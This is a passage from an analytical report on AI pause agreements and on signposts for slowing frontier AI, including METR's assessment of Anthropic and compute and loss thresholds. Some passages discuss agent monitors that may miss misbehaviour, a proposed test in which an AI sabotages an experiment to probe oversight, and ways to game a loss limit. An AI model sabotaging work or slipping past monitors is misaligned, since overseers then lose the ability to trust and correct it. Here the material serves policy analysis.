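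A bigger problem is that the five measures don't protect the option very well. They deal mainly with hardware and politics, and none of them prevents the developments that Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse. Even if a government had a perfect register of chips, a company could still train a model that makes the register useless. Barnett's own reasoning therefore supports going further than the recommendations. If nobody can tell whether the next model will be the dangerous one, the only certain way to avoid the danger is not to train that model.

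Whether a government should slow AI development now to preserve its ability to act later depends on how likely the next few models are to cross the line where that ability is lost. Suppose keeping that ability is worth 100 units to the government, and a measure would prevent its loss this year. A measure that costs 0.1 units is worth taking if the chance of loss is above 0.1%, while a slowdown that costs 10 units is worth it only if the chance is above 10%. A government can't estimate that chance just from not knowing where the line is. Nobody knew where it was in 2023 either, and a rule of stopping whenever its location is unknown would have stopped AI development then.

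So Barnett's argument supports preparation on almost any estimate of the danger, but it supports a slowdown only if you think there is a substantial chance of crossing the line soon. Barnett argues that there is reason to think so because the leading companies are racing to automate their own research. A slowdown might also be the only way to finish the preparations in time, since robust monitoring of chips doesn't exist yet.

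### Whether to stop in the fog

Häggström starts from the same uncertainty but concludes that AI companies should stop. He compares their situation to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. The image goes back at least to an April 2026 talk, whose title he calls deliberately melodramatic in *The fog is thick*. In the version aimed at Amodei, the car is going 90 km/h, the driver can hardly see his hand in front of him, and Amodei suggests slowing to 50.

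After Amodei's November essay, Häggström decided that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure. Anthropic had promised only that it would not use a new frontier model to improve later ones for the first 14 days after training. Häggström estimates that if control is lost after six more generations of models, those waits will total 84 days, and he considers even six generations optimistic. In response to a new METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Crunch time is now more than ever* that humanity must pull the emergency brakes "pretty much immediately".

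Slowing a car in fog sometimes saves the driver. At 90 km/h a car needs about 70 metres to stop on a dry road, and at 50 km/h it needs less than 30. A driver who can see 40 metres ahead can therefore stop before a cliff edge at the lower speed but not at the higher one. A driver who can see nothing will go over the edge at either speed, though later at the lower one. For AI, visibility corresponds to how early a warning appears, and stopping distance to how far development gets before a government can act on that warning. If there will be no warning, Häggström is right that slowing down merely postpones the disaster, unless people use the extra time to reduce the danger.

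Amodei thinks they can. He argues that the risks depend on how people build and govern AI, and rejects the picture of it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The dangers may therefore become clearer during a slowdown. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that slowing is pointless, but it favours a slowdown long enough for researchers to learn something important, and 14 days is unlikely to be enough.

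A stronger objection to stopping unilaterally is that other developers can continue. Anthropic can stop its own development, and the United States can stop all American companies, but neither can stop China by doing so. This objection was central to a late 2026 argument over a strategy called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), which the blogger Scott Alexander opposed. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander supports a global pause and objects only to campaigning mainly for companies to stop on their own.

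If no pause can be agreed, Alexander wants to leave room for the more careful companies to get as far ahead as possible, use their lead to work on safety, and release their systems just before others overtake them. Vitalik Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that in practice this is almost the same plan as simply wanting one's own side to win. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says this was never his preference. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take the danger most seriously.

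Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world has an unconditional duty to take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. This is persuasive if stopping delays the disaster. But if a less careful developer then takes the lead and causes the disaster at about the same time, the developer that stopped has avoided causing it without making anyone much safer.

A pause doesn't require a promise to stay paused. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that halts its capability research, moves the staff to safety and products, and resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. The AI Futures Project also wants a conditional pause during negotiations with China, partly to show that America is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

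A conditional stop answers much of the objection about rivals, because a country with a lead of several months can halt for some weeks without losing it. Its weak point is the decision to resume. Irving points out that a company that promises a conditional pause must later act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing, and that companies tend not to do this. A government would face the same difficulty and might also restart in a hurry.

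### How long an agreement can hold

A parked car can wait for the fog to lift, but two rival countries may not be able to stay paused for long. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the takeoff model behind the risk ceilings to a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed a, copying closes a share δ of the gap each month, and the gap is G₀ when the leader halts, the follower catches up after

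T = (1/δ)·ln(1 + δG₀/a)

months. Gan chose the numbers to match the AI Futures Project's guess that a halted leader would stay ahead for about 12 months. For a six-month lead to last that long, copying must supply about four fifths of the follower's progress at the start.

In this scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with heavy safety research, lowers it to 29%, and a 12-month pause by both lowers it to 27%. An agreement's main advantage is that it can last longer. A 24-month pause by both lowers the risk to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish the takeoff ends the danger from the other. If it doesn't, the 24-month pause still leaves a 79% risk.

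Some limits that apply only to the leader increase global risk. The monthly risk ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's own systems, but if the follower is racing, it raises global risk from 80% to 97%. This is because it slows the leader late in the takeoff, which lets the follower catch up while both have highly dangerous systems.

The longer an agreement to pause lasts, the less time one side has to discover the other's cheating and respond, because both countries keep adding chips. The gap between their models stays the same, but a secret project has more computing power the later it starts. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if its project began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year later, and 5.7 months if it began after two years.

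Gan then asks when both countries would still choose to comply. In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats without an answer, and 1.0 if both race. Inspectors discover cheating at a rate of m times a month. If the cheat needs w months to overtake, the chance that they fail to discover it in time is e^(−mw), and cheating doesn't pay as long as

e^(−mw)·(3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

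Deterring cheating requires mw to be at least 0.383, where m is the amount of inspection and w is the follower's catch-up time in months. Inspection lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and avoiding a race raises it by 1.5. Neither country will accept a net loss, so m can be at most 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this minimum in month 18.9 of the pause, after which enough inspection to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

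Changing one assumption at a time moves the date considerably:

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader takes two months to restart after discovering cheating | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
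| The follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Gan makes clear that the payoffs and inspection costs are invented, so the direction of these changes is more informative than the dates. The example also assumes milder risks than the takeoff scenario does. With the scenario's risks, racing is so deadly that a threat to restart isn't believable until safety research has reduced the danger, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, avoiding a race is worth less, and the agreement can't last beyond the first few days.

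Deterrence is also a low standard in this model, because at the minimum level of inspection, a country that cheated would still have a 68% chance of overtaking before anyone found out. Inspections good enough to cut that to 10% would cost more than three times what either country would pay, even on the first day. But overtaking may matter less than the model assumes. In the main scenario, a leader that failed to respond for the whole 36-month pause would fall behind for a time but still finish the takeoff first.

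The time left to act shrinks because computing power grows, and an agreement could limit that growth too. If neither country added chips, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months or more, well above the 6.89 months that the main example requires, though secret improvements in training methods could still shorten it. A freeze on chips would be much more expensive than the measures Barnett recommends, but it would depend on the same tracking of chip production. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which America and China pause from 2035 to 2040, would probably need a limit of this kind on chips, because five years is longer than any agreement lasts in Gan's main examples.

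An agreement to pause can last only a limited time, which starts running when the pause begins, so pausing early uses up some of that time on weaker models. But an agreement lasts longer when the follower has much less computing power, so a government that waits for China to catch up may find that no agreement can hold. Negotiating and developing inspection methods before the pause doesn't use up any of the time. In the main example, halving the cost of inspection before the pause begins adds almost 13 months to the time an agreement can last.

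## Signposts from AI doing AI research

A government that prepares now to slow AI development later needs to know when to start slowing it. Many researchers would judge this mainly by how much AI research AI systems are doing. A failed safety test or an accident is useful as a warning only if people can respond before much stronger models arrive. If research goes twice as fast, models that would have arrived two years after a warning arrive after one, while legislators and inspectors work no faster. Oversight inside the companies can fall behind too. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company was producing so much code with Claude's help that human review had become a bottleneck.

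Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading AI researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company staff that this automation would lead to explosive progress. The researchers disagreed over whether governments should set red lines, though nearly all favoured more transparency.

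The feared outcome is usually called an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating itself until it reaches superintelligence. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that it might be difficult to detect or rule out such an explosion in advance. At the time, outsiders depended almost entirely on the information companies chose to release. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released far more, but still voluntarily.

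### Code and researchers' output

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest figure to collect. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding tool in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

Lines of code are a poor measure of research. One line that fixes a training method can be worth more than a thousand lines of charts and tests. A writer on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. The share of code written by AI also can't exceed 100%, so it can't rise much further as a warning.

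The amount of code per person can keep growing. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, tried to work out what the figure implies (Kwa 2026). If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents more than double a researcher's effective output under every model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree. Many Anthropic staff believe Claude's code has caught up with human code in quality, but it could still be less concise.

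Companies can also ask their researchers how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its researchers, and the median answer was that a model called Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic suspected the true figure was somewhat lower. People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

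In February 2026 Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that its models carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing reply as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence. It also objected that the argument left out how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

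OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June they had worked less than people. However, an agent may achieve much less in an hour than a person, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in 2025, but they had more computing power.

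OpenAI thinks overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures. But it believes it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Why automating most tasks may not speed research up much

Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks and takes 20 days. Nine of the tasks, such as writing code and fixing bugs, take ten days in total. The tenth, training a test model on the company's chips, takes the other ten days. If AI did the nine tasks instantly, it would automate 90% of the tasks, but the project would still take ten days, so research would go only twice as fast. If AI did them five times as fast as people, the project would take 12 days, so research would go about 1.7 times as fast.

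Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share p of the original working time by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

1/[(1 − p) + p/s]

In the example p is 0.5, because the nine tasks take half the time.

Amdahl's law also implies that research can speed up suddenly. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, research goes ten times as fast, and if it does 99%, a hundred times as fast. A modest speed-up today isn't very reassuring if AI may soon take over the remaining work.

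Much of AI research is deciding what to try next. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments when a researcher had chosen poorly. It showed models the work up to that point and had another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compare each model's proposed next step with the researcher's. The proposal from the best model of November 2025 was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's was judged better 64% of the time in April 2026. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals were judged better only about 20% of the time. Researchers also have to wait for chips, and better judgement doesn't make a training run finish sooner.

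Researchers aren't quite as stuck as in the example, because they can plan experiments better or work on something else while the chips are busy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, therefore assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally and can partly replace each other:

research output = √(labour × computing power)

With the same chips, doubling output takes four times the labour.

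Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes even more labour, because models improve through larger training runs as well as better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. If training runs keep growing at the same rate, methods have to contribute three units to raise the total from two to four. By the formula, that requires nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to perhaps ten because faster work uses up the easy ideas sooner.

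Other estimates of the productivity gain needed to double the pace of AI progress differ a lot. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about five times, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's forecasting model at around eight. Anthropic's estimate was about 40 times, roughly ten times the gain it was seeing. Cotra notes that by autumn some Anthropic staff were informally reporting that internal models made them 12 times as productive. That would be more than enough to double progress on three of these estimates, but far too little on Anthropic's. A government can't infer the speed of AI progress from researchers' productivity without settling this dispute, so it would do better to measure progress directly.

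### What Anthropic published in September 2026

A few days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on the share of the company's research that AI does, how well the company oversees its agents, and where its computing power goes.

To measure automation, the company grades its research work by how much of it Claude does. At level 3 Claude collaborates with people, at level 4 it leads, and at level 5 it works entirely on its own. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. A Korean account of the post, 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), lists the other results and what outsiders would need in order to check them:

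| Measure | Result | What outsiders would need |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research by level, August | Over 90% at level 3 or above, 26% at level 4, none at level 5 | A method that all companies share, and someone else to check the model that does the grading |
| Oversight of agents, August | Monitors covered 100% of agents' actions and blocked 0.002%; people reviewed about 50 cases a week | The rate at which monitors catch known misbehaviour, and independent attempts to get past them |
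| Computing power, 13 to 20 July | Safety received 6% of the computing power for AI research, and 12% of the part for AI-led research | Definitions of the categories, and a repeat of the sorting on a random sample |

Anthropic used its own models as graders, and a Claude model might be too generous to another Claude's work. If the company changes the grader, the trend can also shift even if the work stays the same. These effects seem unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but they could move the figure by several points, which matters if a rule is triggered at a fixed percentage.

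The share that AI leads doesn't measure speed, either. If 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain is presumably larger, because Claude also speeds up the work it collaborates on.

The oversight figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents active at once on its busiest platform alone. Full coverage means a monitor sees every action, but the monitor may not recognise a bad one. A block rate of 0.002% could mean the agents almost never misbehave, or that the monitors miss most of the misbehaviour.

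The 6% for safety covers a single week, but it is close to the 5% that Gan assumes for a developer going at full speed. Anthropic calls computing power one of the easiest inputs to verify (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*), but companies can move it around quickly. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, their computing power in the workloads it tracked fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed.

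In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed a broader set of measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They suggest tracking how researchers spend their time, what share of research spending goes to capital rather than people, and how often AI systems subvert the work. They worry that capability tests may not reflect real automation, and that automation may speed up capabilities more than safety. They also propose that companies direct an AI system to sabotage an experiment and see whether their normal oversight catches it. This would help with the problem in Anthropic's oversight figures because it tests whether the monitors work.

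None of these measures has a threshold for action. As *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out, Chan and colleagues give no clear limit for excessive automation, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed one for the figures it publishes.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall speed of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR, but let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse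 the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the conclusion to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

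The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The calculation includes models that Anthropic has not released, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the case for a faster trend depends on them. Among the public models alone, a single jump when Mythos arrived could explain the whole change.

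With models from all developers included, the speed-up is only 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its progress since, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop progress from accelerating further.

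Outsiders can't check the most important parts of METR's analysis. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose which of them depended on hidden evidence. But the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up and its analysis of bottlenecks. METR says that much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

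The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the speedup in Anthropic's progress in late 2025 may have come from training models to reason at length, rather than from coding agents. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it began this kind of training in 2024, and nobody credited coding agents for that because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic may have made the same gain a year later. If AI were now adding a second doubling, one might expect the frontier as a whole to have sped up twice, but it has not. Epoch AI also finds one large acceleration in the best scores, of 90% in April 2024, and links it to reasoning models.

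METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its claim is mainly about why progress is still so fast, and the redactions weaken this part of its case most. New training methods should leave Anthropic progressing at a faster but steady rate, whereas AI that speeds up its own development should make progress accelerate further, and should soon do the same at OpenAI. A year of scores from one company is too little evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

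### Forecasts after the assessment

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of its forecasters now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. The forecaster who expected it soonest had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence was the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

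METR's result surprised many people who follow this closely. Mowshowitz, who wasn't surprised, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's automation figures and got near-complete automation by the end of 2027. Todd's forecast agrees with the AI Futures Project's but adds little independent support, since both depend on data from inside Anthropic. Six months of figures graded by the company's own models are also a weak basis for a fifteen-month forecast.

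In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he now expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he had thought. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating without more chips. Labour has already made progress about twice as fast while computing power kept growing at the same rate, so chips are not a strict limit now, though they could become one later. Even without runaway acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts that the world could handle that.

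How much time a government has after full automation depends heavily on whether chips limit further progress. The 18-month takeoff in the AI Futures Project's scenario assumes that AI keeps speeding up its own improvement. If chips prove to be the limit, the takeoff would take longer, but full automation would still come early.

### Whether AI research has already passed a trigger

One company, Anthropic, set a level in advance. Under the version of its safety policy in force since July 2026, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold, as Cotra explains. The first is that Anthropic sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that this is plausibly due to AI automating the work, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

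Anthropic's public risk report in August put the gain from AI at less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

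Cotra is probably right, but only narrowly. The central estimate of 1.9 is so close to two, and its interval so wide, that nobody can show whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. The second condition leaves more room for argument. If AI accounts for only 80% of a doubling, one reader can say that AI has not doubled progress and another that AI plausibly caused the doubling. A company that wanted to delay could argue about either condition for months.

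The measurement also comes late, because METR needed about a year of scores to find the change. A year at double speed brings as much progress as two years at the old pace, so a government that waits for proof of a doubling will act well after it happens. It could instead set a lower threshold, such as 1.5 times the old pace, or act once outside evaluators think a doubling is more likely than not. METR's main estimate would meet both tests or come very close, although some of its alternative analyses fall short of 1.5.

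A doubling is a reasonable trigger for moderate pacing, because it halves the time people have to respond to every later warning, whatever the models are like. It is weaker evidence that a catastrophe is near. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, even though those models may have crossed the threshold. A better trigger for a much stricter slowdown would be AI doing whole categories of research without people, since the takeoff in the AI Futures Project's scenario begins at roughly that point. In August, Anthropic judged that none of its work had reached that level.

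## Signposts from compute, training loss and benchmark scores

METR's assessment of Anthropic came late, and outsiders can't check much of it. A government would prefer a signpost that it can read before a dangerous model exists, that outsiders can check, that rises with the danger, and that companies can't easily manipulate. No measure in use does well on all four:

| Measure | Readable before the model exists? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it track danger? | Hard to game? |
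|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Mostly, from chips and electricity | Poorly, and worse each year | Fairly |
| Pretraining loss | Partly, because developers can forecast it | Only with access to the model | Partly | No |
| General benchmark scores | No | Yes, for released models | Loosely | Fairly, because a poor score costs sales |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | No | Only with good access | Best, but only for the danger tested | Only if everyone tries to get the highest score |

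### Counting operations

A developer can calculate training compute before it starts. Pretraining takes about six operations for each of the model's internal values (parameters) and each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is

C ≈ 6·N·D

Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. If each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 100,000 chips need 29 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how long they ran can calculate the most computation the company could have used for training there, without seeing the model.

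Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute to capability tests as a trigger for this reason, and because a test for a specific danger can't reveal one that nobody thought of. Several laws already use compute thresholds. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26. Crossing these thresholds triggers duties such as safety testing and reporting. It doesn't trigger a slowdown, but a government could use the same kind of threshold for that.

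In December 2026 it became clear that the higher number was badly out of date. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. A fuller account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that many used far less, and that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without exceeding 10^26 in a single run.

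The California law covers a developer once it has trained any model above the compute threshold, so Anthropic may well be covered anyway. But duties tied to a particular model, such as publishing a report when it is released, don't apply to a model below the threshold, however capable it is. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25.

The cause is algorithmic progress, the better training methods that, on the estimates Barnett cites, cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a government sets a threshold of 10^26 in December 2026 because it has good reason to think that a model of that size would be dangerous. Two years later, a developer could train an equally capable model with much less:

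| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed in December 2028 | Chips needed for a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 100,000 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 1,000 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 28 |

The original threshold misses the model at any of these rates of progress. A threshold of 10^25 would barely catch the model after two years at the slowest rate, but at ten times a year it would stop catching the model after one year. Lowering the threshold further would cover more models that nobody worries about. At 10^25 it already covers GPT-4, which took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations.

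The bottom row of the table is probably exaggerated. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help large training runs much more than small ones. In its hypothetical example, a new design makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. If recent progress came from such methods, someone with 28 chips would benefit from it much less than a frontier company, and a single yearly rate couldn't describe both.

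Training compute also doesn't measure how long a model will later be allowed to think. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that frontier AI laws largely assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable models, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. Caputo also thought pretraining might be reaching its limits, which looked plausible in January 2025 but now looks less convincing than the rest of his argument.

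Compute is still useful to governments as a signpost. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The number of chips a company controls is therefore a good guide to whether inspectors should watch it, although they can't rely on the size of its largest training run to decide when to step in.

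### A limit on training loss

Instead of counting operations, a government could measure how much a model learned from them. Pretraining loss is the average of how surprised the model is by each token of a text it hasn't seen before. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(1/n)·(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it would be 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

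In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures on 22 November 2026 and argued that developers should adopt the measure as a shared standard. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-back sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend show loss falling four to ten times as fast.

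Pachocki argues that training loss sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests do, and is available before reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own. Developers can also forecast it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so a regulator could ask for a forecast before a large run begins.

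Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732. At the pace since February, the company would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later. He also expects the main ways of checking models to get worse over the same period, including reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

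He therefore proposes common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone. This comes closer to a real trigger than any other industry-wide proposal from a leading company, but the level, the milestone and who would judge compliance are still to be settled.

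Nothing ties 0.70 to a particular danger. Another Mowshowitz post, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A limit of this kind is more like an agreement to stop and check for danger each time loss falls by a set amount. That could be sensible when people don't know where the danger is, but it gives a government no reason to prefer 0.70 to 0.75 or 0.65.

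Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's measurements, and GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761 on OpenAI's, although the two are about equally capable. The companies tested their models on different texts and split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise of 12, the one that divides it into 12 tokens has a loss of 1.0 and the one that divides it into 16 has a loss of 0.75. Evaluators could probably fix this by measuring surprise per character on a text that every company's models have to predict.

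### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) answered in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. These are four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

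| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also points to the jump from GPT-4o to o3 and attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

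The opposite mismatch also occurred when OpenAI's loss began falling faster in early 2026 but the capability indexes showed no matching change. Three METR researchers suggest that models differ in a second respect, how well they use additional tokens when working on a problem, and that the balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models (Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)). If this hypothesis is right, loss and test scores measure partly separate things, and a government that followed only one would miss some of the progress.

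The sudden fall in loss is also not good evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. A commenter on *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then got the benefit of two years of ordinary research all at once. Anthropic's curve fits this explanation fairly well, since it also steepened in 2026, but less clearly, and had been falling more steadily beforehand.

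Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game a loss limit while giving up almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. Subtler tricks, such as changing how training winds down at the end, would be harder to spot. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company loses nothing by making it look worse. Auditors could read the training code, or train the model a little further to bring out ability that the company had hidden. But a company that wasn't trying to game the limit might still have good reasons to stop training its models to predict the next token at all, and auditors would have to handle those cases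 too.

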